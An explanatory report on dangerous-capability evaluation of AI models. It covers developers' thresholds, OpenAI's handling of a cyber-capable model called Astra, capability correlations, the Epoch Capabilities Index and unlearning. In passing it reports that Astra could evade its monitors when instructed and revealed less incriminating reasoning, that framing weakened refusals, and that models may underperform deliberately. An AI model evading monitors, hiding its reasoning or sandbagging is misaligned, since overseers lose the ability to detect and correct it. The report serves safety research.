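Comparing a model with experts shows whether it could supply knowledge that an attacker would otherwise have to recruit an expert to get. It doesn't show whether a novice could use that knowledge, which the 2025 laboratory trial tested. For a threshold about novices, the more relevant baseline is a novice with an internet connection.

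Three scientists at SecureBio also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. The models usually steered risky requests towards general advice, but a harmless-sounding explanation could weaken their refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern. The scores are far too high to rule out that GPT-5.5 would enable an attack, though they can't prove that it would.

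### What a low score proves, and for how long

A low score would have supported a much stronger conclusion. Safety researchers call the reasoning an argument from inability: if the threat requires a certain skill, and a model with that skill would pass the test, then a model that fails despite the evaluators' best efforts can't supply the skill. Google relies on this reasoning when it treats any model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk to develop and release.

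The argument doesn't depend on the model's safeguards or propensities. If a model can't help with a weapon, a thief who steals it and removes its refusals gains nothing. But the argument needs a test that is easier than the attack itself and elicitation at least as good as an attacker's. If the test requires things an attacker could do without, such as perfect recall of a protocol that is available online, a model could fail it and still be dangerous.

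Even a sound argument from inability applies only to one model, used with the tools and techniques available when it was tested. Someone may later find a better way to prompt the model or connect it to better software, and its successor will probably be more capable. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the test, and they need to know how close the last model came to the threshold.

Google sets alert thresholds low enough to give a warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 40 hours critical and tests its models every six months. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, they grow about 2.6-fold between tests, so the alert threshold should be about 15 hours. If they doubled every 90 days, it would have to be about 10 hours. Google says it may test more often or move its alert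 thresholds if progress makes the margin too small.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a fixed sixfold buffer so that models could scale up considerably after a test without crossing the threshold. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish such a buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how later research and scaling would affect a model's performance.

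### How three developers set their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI research, but they differ in which other dangers they cover and in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes.

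| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research; stealth and situational awareness |
| Levels | Two for weapons, one for each other danger | High and Critical | Tracked (significant harm) and Critical (severe harm) |
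| Main evidence | A reasoned case, with no fixed tests | Benchmarks and expert assessments | Early-warning tests, expert assessments |
| After a model crosses a threshold | Planned protections for each threshold, and regular reports on the remaining risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at the Critical level |

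A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The same model could cross a threshold at one company and not at another. A model like Astra would count as critical at OpenAI for its cyberattack capability, but Anthropic's four thresholds don't include a separate one for cyberattacks. The companies also define their thresholds for automating AI research differently. Google's requires a model that can do the work of any of Google's teams improving AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's requires either the doubling in the pace of progress described in the previous section or a model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

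None of the three frameworks gives a pass mark. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's doesn't discuss the details of its tests. Anthropic's policy once specified its evaluations in advance, but the company stopped doing this in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they stood for. It also found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Leaving the tests open lets evaluators replace a saturated one, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to say that a developer has ignored its own threshold.

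Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from the protections it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to every measure it thinks the danger requires.

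### When a test can no longer rule danger out

Developers usually lose the ability to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous before they have proof that it is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold in its policy at the time, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy required only for models above the threshold.

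OpenAI went through the whole sequence with Astra in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

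By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its perfect score on ExploitBench was not enough to show this, partly because the model might have seen the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore put together a set of 20 newer flaws, on which Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra target a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. This matched the wording of the threshold more closely than any benchmark did, although the threshold's reference to "many" systems was still open to interpretation.

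OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company could no longer argue that the model was incapable of severe harm, so it argued that its safeguards made such harm sufficiently unlikely. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers look for misuse, other monitors can stop the model if it takes unauthorised actions, and only selected users get the most advanced cyber abilities.

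The reasoning about maximum performance also applies to these safeguards. If 8.5% of jailbreak attempts succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and repeated attempts might lead OpenAI to restrict the account. The refusal rate alone is weak evidence of safety, and the safety case depends on how well the layers of safeguards work together.

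The safety case also depends on what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic expects early safety arguments about misaligned AI in high-stakes settings to rest mainly on what models can't do. Later ones would add internal restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Astra never cheated in OpenAI's simulated tests, which is evidence of this last kind. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Both findings weaken the safety case because they make monitoring less effective.

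A developer can also argue that its model adds little to the existing danger. Google may consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since releasing its own would then probably add little risk. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but its board and an independent trust must approve the decision if the argument is a major factor. The argument can be correct for each release while the total danger still grows, because every developer can point to someone else's model. Developers will also be able to use it more often if open-weight models stay only a few months behind.

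## Measuring how closely a test tracks general capability

A developer that skips new biology tests because a model's general scores have barely changed is assuming that dangerous capability follows general capability. Anyone with scores from a couple of dozen models can check how well that assumption holds for a particular test. The usual measure is the capability correlation, which is the rank correlation between the models' scores on the test and their scores on a general capability index. It is +1 when the models fall in the same order on both, −1 when the orders are reversed, and around 0 when the two are unrelated.

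### From benchmark scores to a correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the models on a set of ordinary capability benchmarks and put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't count for more than the others.
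2. Find the table's first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights on the benchmarks that spreads the models out as much as possible. Each model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results.
3. Run the same models on the safety test and, where necessary, reverse the scores so that higher means safer.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

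In symbols, for model i:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

capability correlation = Spearman correlation across models (capability score, safety score)

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank. If n models have no tied scores, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They analysed 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, separately from 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text. The first principal component, a single score that combines results from all twelve benchmarks, accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'.

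The capability scores are only meaningful relative to the other models in the set. Among the chat models, they ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the analyst has to check that stronger models get higher scores, because otherwise every correlation will have the wrong sign.

Suppose five models, ranked from 1 (least capable) to 5 (most capable), score 30, 42, 61, 55 and 78 on a test of hazardous knowledge. The table shows the calculation for these scores and for 100 minus each score, a reversed scale on which higher means safer.

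| Capability rank | Score | Rank of score | d² | Inverted score | Rank of inverted score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 58 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 61 | 4 | 1 | 39 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 55 | 3 | 1 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 78 | 5 | 0 | 22 | 1 | 16 |
| Total | | | 2 | | | 38 |

The original scores give 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = +0.9, and the inverted scores give 1 − (6 × 38)/(5 × 24) = −0.9. The models are the same in both cases, so readers can't interpret a correlation unless the report also states what a higher score means.

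### The results from 2024

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means 0.822. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. For chat models, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treat correlations below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with all scores oriented so that higher means safer.

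| Test | What raises the score | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting more attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Getting more questions wrong | −87.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Getting more questions wrong | −81.1% |
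| WMDP, cybersecurity | Getting more questions wrong | −86.0% |

Ren and colleagues class both ETHICS and the sycophancy test as machine ethics, but the two tests' correlations with general capability have opposite signs. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while the sycophancy test measures how the model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the opposite signs, but they warn against using it to predict correlations without measuring them.

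The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has separate sets of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and is ordinarily scored by the share a model answers correctly. Researchers also use it to judge methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Lower accuracy is better for that purpose, and Ren and colleagues inverted the accuracy to fit their rule that higher means safer. The correlations are negative only because of this inversion. With ordinary accuracy, they are +87.5% for biology, +81.1% for chemistry and +86.0% for cybersecurity, so more capable models generally knew more of the hazardous material.

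The jailbreak results depended much more on the kind of model. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −31.4% among chat models but −79.2% among base models. Base models have had no refusal training, so an attack probably succeeds whenever the model can write the harmful answer. Among chat models, differences in refusal training would weaken the link between capability and attack success.

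These figures all describe open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and when they scored GPT-4o separately, it clearly outscored every model in that analysis. WMDP has also become largely saturated since then, so repeating the calculation with today's leading models would be much less informative.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

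The method above needs a result for every model on every benchmark. That is feasible for a set of open models from about the same time, but developers rarely run a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles missing results by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this method. If one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one, the ECI can still compare them by using results from models that took both tests.

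Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the item response curve familiar from single questions, but applies it to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes (α) are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates these two models better, but it covers a narrower range of models because its scores rise from 20% to 80% over only about 13 ECI points, compared with about 35 for WeirdML.

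The index drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing. The fit uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumptions about a model's release date or training compute. Each ECI score has a 90% interval, except those of the two models that fix the scale.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI interval depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain may not mean the same thing at every level. This matters less for a capability correlation than for charts of progress, because Spearman's formula uses only the order of the models.

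Other evidence suggests that the order is reasonable. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the ECI with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.918 across 53 models. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of only 62.1% between Chatbot Arena and their own capability score. These results don't contradict each other, because they used different indices and models. A correlation depends on the test, the index and the set of models, so a report should name all three.

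Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks in it, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. That comparison is partly circular, because each benchmark helps determine the index. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which was 0.73 overall and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, is a fairer standard for judging an outside test. A dangerous-capability test with a correlation of about 0.7 therefore follows general ability roughly as closely as one ordinary benchmark follows another.

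The most relevant published indices for dangerous capabilities are Epoch AI's Cyber ECI and SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index. Epoch AI doesn't give a correlation between the Cyber ECI and the general index in its description of the method, and SecureBio gave none when it announced its index. Anyone could calculate one from the published scores, but the method may account for part of the cyber correlation. Epoch AI first estimates the difficulty of the cyber and general benchmarks together, on the assumption that each model has a single underlying ability, and then uses the cyber difficulties to calculate each model's cyber score. Correlating the general index with the raw scores of one cyber test would avoid this problem.

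*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports such a calculation well, though it tests forecasting in simulated worlds, not dangerous capabilities. It gives the correlation between the ECI and each of nine scores, reverses the scores for which lower is better, and states the number of models (24 in nearly every case) and a 95% interval. All nine correlations are positive. A combination of the nine scores correlates more strongly with the ECI than any single score does, partly because averaging cancels some of the noise. Noise in a dangerous-capability test would likewise make its link with general capability look weaker than it is. Changing the prompts moved individual models by as many as 13 places in the ranking, so a test can separate strong models from weak ones and still rank individual models unreliably.

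### Too few models, and too many from one developer

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm and R-Judge, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. When the researchers had results for only seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

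The correlation between the two safety tests fell as more models were included, and so did a correlation with general capability. The correlation between MMLU scores and the ability to recognise harmless behaviour was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for twenty.

Small sets of models often produce strong correlations by chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. An approximate 95% interval makes the uncertainty visible:

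interval = tanh(artanh(ρ) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

The correlation of −0.64 across seven models has a confidence interval from about −0.94 to +0.22, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The interval for the WMDP biology result, which used 26 models and ordinary accuracy, is about 0.74 to 0.94, so there is very likely a link, though its exact strength is uncertain.

This formula treats every model as independent evidence, which overstates the evidence when several models come from one family. Eight of Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models were Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. If a developer trains eight sizes in much the same way, the larger ones will probably do better on both the capability benchmarks and the hazard test, and the eight results are weak evidence of how other developers' models behave.

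Wang and colleagues checked the +0.02 correlation by recalculating it with one developer left out at a time, and it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They also calculated correlations within each developer's models, using a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models did better at Anthropic (+0.71, five models) and OpenAI (+0.59, eight models), but worse at Qwen (−0.90, five models) and Mistral (−1.00, four models). Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect reversal like Mistral's would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Across the six developers with at least four models, the weighted average correlation was −0.14.

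### Old models and new ones

Newer models are usually more capable than older ones, so anything else that has changed over the years will tend to correlate with general capability. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

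A correlation across model generations can hide the opposite relationship within each one. For example, three old models and three new ones might rank 1 to 6 in capability, with 6 the highest, and 3, 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4 on a hazard test. Within each generation, the more capable model always scores lower, so the rank correlation is −1. But every new model outscores every old one, and the correlation for all six is +0.54. Reporting only this figure would suggest that the test could help rank two models released in the same month, when it would get their order wrong every time.

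Analysts can calculate the correlation separately for models released within a year or so of each other, if they have enough of them. Another option is a partial correlation, which removes the part of both scores that release date can predict:

1. Rank the models by capability, by test score and by release date.
2. Use a regression to predict the capability ranks from the date ranks, and a second one to predict the test ranks from the date ranks.
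3. Correlate what is left over from the two predictions.

Wang and colleagues use the same technique to remove the effect of general capability when they compare two safety tests. Removing the effect of release date can also remove some of the genuine correlation, because models have become more capable over time. The overall correlation is more useful for judging whether danger has grown across generations, while the correlation within a generation is more useful for choosing between current models.

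### One test, several metrics

Whether a test appears to track general capability can depend on how developers score the answers. Wang and colleagues calculated four scores from the same R-Judge answers and correlated each with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, across 20 models.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
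| Specificity | Share of harmless records the model labels harmless | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Recall | Share of unsafe records the model labels unsafe | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of specificity and recall | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) | +0.76 | +0.62 |

A model can raise its specificity just by calling more records harmless, and its recall by calling more of them unsafe. To raise its balanced accuracy, it has to tell the two apart. That takes more understanding, so it makes sense that balanced accuracy has a stronger link with MMLU. F1 is R-Judge's official metric, but a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of records that are unsafe. For R-Judge p is 0.527, so such a model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

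Ren and colleagues found an even larger effect in tests of calibration, which measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They compared two measures of calibration error with accuracy on MMLU, again reversing the scores so that higher was better. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. In the simplest case, if a model is right with probability p and always states that confidence, its calibration error is zero but the second term is p(1 − p). A model that is right 60% of the time therefore gets 0.24, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

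For AgentHarm, Wang and colleagues use one minus the harm score as the safety score, so failed attempts at harmful tasks count as safe. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models by this measure and had the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have scored well partly because it was not capable enough to complete the tasks. A few more models like it would lower the correlation between safety scores and capability, even if they were just as willing to do harm as the other models.

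### Saturation, refusals and missing answers

Scores on a saturated test stop tracking capability even if every question depends on capability. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, score 60, 85, 97, 96 and 95. The last three scores differ by no more than a couple of unlucky questions, but Spearman's formula gives those differences full weight, so the correlation is only 0.6. Tests that are too hard cause the same problem because most models score close to zero. Before calculating the correlation, an analyst should plot the scores and check how many models are bunched at the top or bottom.

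In a jailbreak test by Wang and colleagues, 11 of the 22 models refused every request under a single attack template, so they tied at the maximum score. Averaging over three templates removed the ties at the top. Adjusted for general capability, the correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test was 0.50 with one template and 0.72 with three.

Refusals can be more damaging, especially if the most capable models refuse the most. In the worked example above, if the strongest model refused half of the questions it would have answered correctly, its hazard test score would drop from 78 to 39 and the correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. Leaving such a model out is safer than including its raw score, but using a version that refuses less is better because it keeps one of the strongest models in the comparison.

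Weak models fail to give usable answers more often than strong ones. InjecAgent, another benchmark in the audit, tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and rose with capability (a correlation of 0.55). Llama 3.1 8B produced 116 valid outputs out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of them. If all its invalid outputs counted as successful attacks, its score would be 12.3%, and if they all counted as safe, it would be 73.7%. Analysts can check whether the correlation between score and capability changes much between these two assumptions.

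The effort put into each test should also match. According to *Frontier Lag*, the ECI uses a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking time. If an evaluator runs a hazard test with little thinking time, models that benefit most from thinking will score lower on it than their ECI would predict.

A correlation does not measure how much scores differ between models. Scores of 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 have the same perfect correlation with capability as scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at the slope, or how much the score changes as capability rises. They found that scores on MACHIAVELLI, a test of how agents behave in text-based adventure games, barely changed from one model to another.

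## What a high correlation means for each kind of test

Suppose a truthfulness benchmark and a test of hazardous biology both have a capability correlation of 0.85. Developers present truthfulness scores as evidence of safety, but the correlation weakens that evidence, because they could probably raise the score just by training a stronger model. Evaluators use the biology test as a warning. The same correlation suggests that the test works for this purpose, and that the next generation of models will know more hazardous biology than the current one.

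Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general capability and training compute. They argue that if a safety property improves whenever models get larger, researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. They count it as a success when a new training method makes a safety property improve with scale, because safety researchers can then move on to other problems. The problem of hazardous knowledge gets worse as models get larger, so the same argument is a reason to work on it.

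A safety property can still be important when its scores correlate highly with general capability. Patients benefit if a medical assistant makes fewer false statements, whatever caused the improvement. But the developer can't credit its safety work for the improvement without evidence of differential progress, Ren and colleagues' term for an improvement in safety relative to the model's other abilities.

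A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since a test that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero. The table gives the most likely interpretations, with each test scored in its usual direction.

| Capability correlation | Safety-property benchmark (higher means safer) | Dangerous-capability evaluation (higher means more dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Better scores may come from general ability alone | The test is probably working, and danger is growing with ability |
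| Near zero | The test measures something separate, or mostly noise | The test is saturated or noisy, refusals have distorted it, or some developers have removed the capability |
| Strongly negative | The behaviour gets worse as models improve | Stronger models are refusing, underperforming or missing the relevant knowledge |

Two versions of the same benchmark can belong in different rows. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short stories. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't contain the answer, and a model that guesses may fall back on a stereotype. The unambiguous version includes the answer in the story, so it mostly tests reading. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −37.3% for the ambiguous version and 76.8% for the unambiguous one. BBQ's creators included the unambiguous version for comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used it as a safety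 metric.

### Can developers use weapons tests for safetywashing?

Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of weapons capabilities are generally not prone to safetywashing. A stronger model normally scores worse on their inverted WMDP scale, so its developer can't pass off the gain in capability as a gain in safety.

That is true when a developer compares a new model with a weaker predecessor, but the inverted score also gives weak models high scores. A model that guesses gets about 25% of questions right, so its inverted score is about 75%. A strong model that gets 80% right has an inverted score of 20%. If its developer removes enough hazardous knowledge to lower accuracy to 50%, the inverted score rises to 50%, still about 25 points below that of the model that guesses.

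The weak model is less useful to an attacker, but it would be misleading to advertise its score as the result of good safety methods or as a sign that the developer's next, stronger model will be safe. A developer could also get a better inverted score by testing carelessly, since poor prompting and uncorrected refusals both lower accuracy.

The word "passed" causes a similar problem. A model may pass its safety evaluations only because it is too weak to reach a capability threshold. The developer can then truthfully announce that the model passed without having done anything to make the next one safe.

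Building a test can also look like more progress than it is. Ren and colleagues describe three sources of safetywashing: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. They were writing about capability research, but a team that writes difficult virology questions is under the same pressures. Developers might use the questions to decide when to add safeguards, but a company might also use them as a target for building a better laboratory assistant.

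GPQA's creators hoped its graduate-level science questions would support experiments in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA had a capability correlation of 77.7%, and concluded that many of the methods developed with such datasets were general improvements in question answering labeled as scalable oversight.

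One remedy is a rule for using a benchmark, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last. In early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures, some metrics controlled for general ability, but later researchers drifted back to metrics that didn't. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks designed to be independent of capability. That independence wouldn't suit a dangerous-capability evaluation, which has to respond to growing ability.

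### Is hazard testing safety work?

The best argument that dangerous-capability evaluation is safety work is that developers act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum ties capability assessments to thresholds that developers set in advance, and developers need a test to know when a model has reached one. Such testing led OpenAI to pause some work on GPT-6 Astra and add safeguards. If the company had looked only at whether Astra refused harmful requests, it would have had much less reason to do either.

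In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give another reason to count these tests as safety work. They argue that an ordinary benchmark measures how well a model performs, while a safety benchmark assesses its potential to cause harm. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but a safety benchmark may rank GPT-5 lower because it, unlike GPT-2, could help design a weapon. On this view, a safety benchmark can measure an ability, as long as it judges that ability by the harm it could cause.

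The opposing argument is that measuring a danger doesn't reduce it, and that the measurement may not be specific to the danger. This argument draws mainly on Ren and colleagues, although they exempt weapons tests from their criticism. They warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. If a "biosecurity" score ranks models in nearly the same order as a general capability index, it may be mostly a second name for general ability. By their standard, a developer also shouldn't claim improved safety just for running a test, because testing doesn't produce differential progress.

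Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives this argument some support in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, separate tests of biology, hacking and AI research partly measure the same thing. He doesn't reject safety testing, but wants developers to base shared safety standards on how well their models predict.

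Both arguments can be right about the same test. A test that mostly measures general ability is still useful for safety if a high score leads the developer to add a filter or delay a release. If no score would have changed what anyone did, the test only measured capability. In either case, the developer can't conclude from the test alone that the model has become safer.

### What a hazard test adds to a general index

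Scores on the biology part of WMDP, measured by ordinary accuracy, had a correlation of 0.875 with general capability. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.77, so general capability accounted for about 77% of the variation in the models' ranks. The other 23% includes chance and refusals as well as real differences in hazardous knowledge. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two model generations is more dangerous would learn little from WMDP that they couldn't learn from a general capability index.

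A general index can also show a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its general index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, a test of autonomy, sped up by 40% that October. The exact timing of such changes is hard to estimate, but someone following only the general index would have noticed a change in pace.

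The general index isn't tied to a particular threat. A score of 150 on Epoch AI's index means a model is about as capable as GPT-5, but nobody can tell from that score whether the model could help a novice assemble a virus. A score on the Virology Capabilities Test can at least be compared with virologists' scores. Hazard tests can also reveal exceptions, as when Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber tests than its general ability suggested.

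But hazard tests cover only the dangers somebody thought to test for. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed dealt only with known, predefined risks. A sharp rise in general capability is a reason to look for dangers that no test covers yet. Anthropic has used both kinds of evidence. It included a version of the general index in its risk-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

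### Residuals

A residual separates what a hazard test adds from what the general index already predicts:

residual = actual score − score predicted from general capability

To get the prediction, an analyst plots hazard scores against general capability for many models and fits a line. Suppose the line is

predicted score = 10 + 0.5 × index.

Suppose two models both score 45 on the hazard test. The first has an index of 70, so its predicted score is 10 + 35 = 45. Its residual is zero, and its score is ordinary. The second has an index of 120, so its predicted score is 10 + 60 = 70. Its residual is −25, and the analyst should find out why it scored so low.

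A negative residual doesn't show which of several possible causes produced it. The developer may have filtered hazardous material out of the training data, or concentrated on programming and left the model weak in biology. The model may have refused many of the questions or underperformed deliberately, or the evaluators may have used poor prompts. Only some of these causes would protect anyone if the weights leaked. A large positive residual is ambiguous too, since it could come from specialised training or from test questions that ended up in the training data.

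Whether −25 is unusual depends on how closely other models follow the line. If their residuals have a standard deviation of 8 points, −25 is about three standard deviations below the prediction and probably isn't due to chance. If the standard deviation is 20, many models will be that far from the line. The analyst should fit the line without the model being tested, because with only about a dozen models, including it could shift the line towards its score. A straight line also fits poorly at the extremes. This one predicts an impossible 110% for an index of 200, so an S-shaped curve, like the one behind Epoch AI's index, would suit a wide range of models better.

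A model with a negative residual can still be dangerous. A third model with an index of 160 and a score of 80 would be 10 points below its predicted 90, yet it would know far more hazardous biology than the first model, whose residual was zero. The evaluator should compare the actual score with the capability threshold and use the residual to judge whether something other than general ability affected the score.

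### Removing hazardous knowledge

Comparing two versions of a model that differ in only one respect gives much clearer evidence than a residual does. Researchers have done this by removing hazardous knowledge from a model and then checking whether it keeps its general ability.

The creators of WMDP tried it in the paper that introduced the test. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed a method of unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. It works on the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Further training minimises

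‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖².

Here h is the activations at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by c, which makes them useless for answering. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original model's.

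| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | Hazardous cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |

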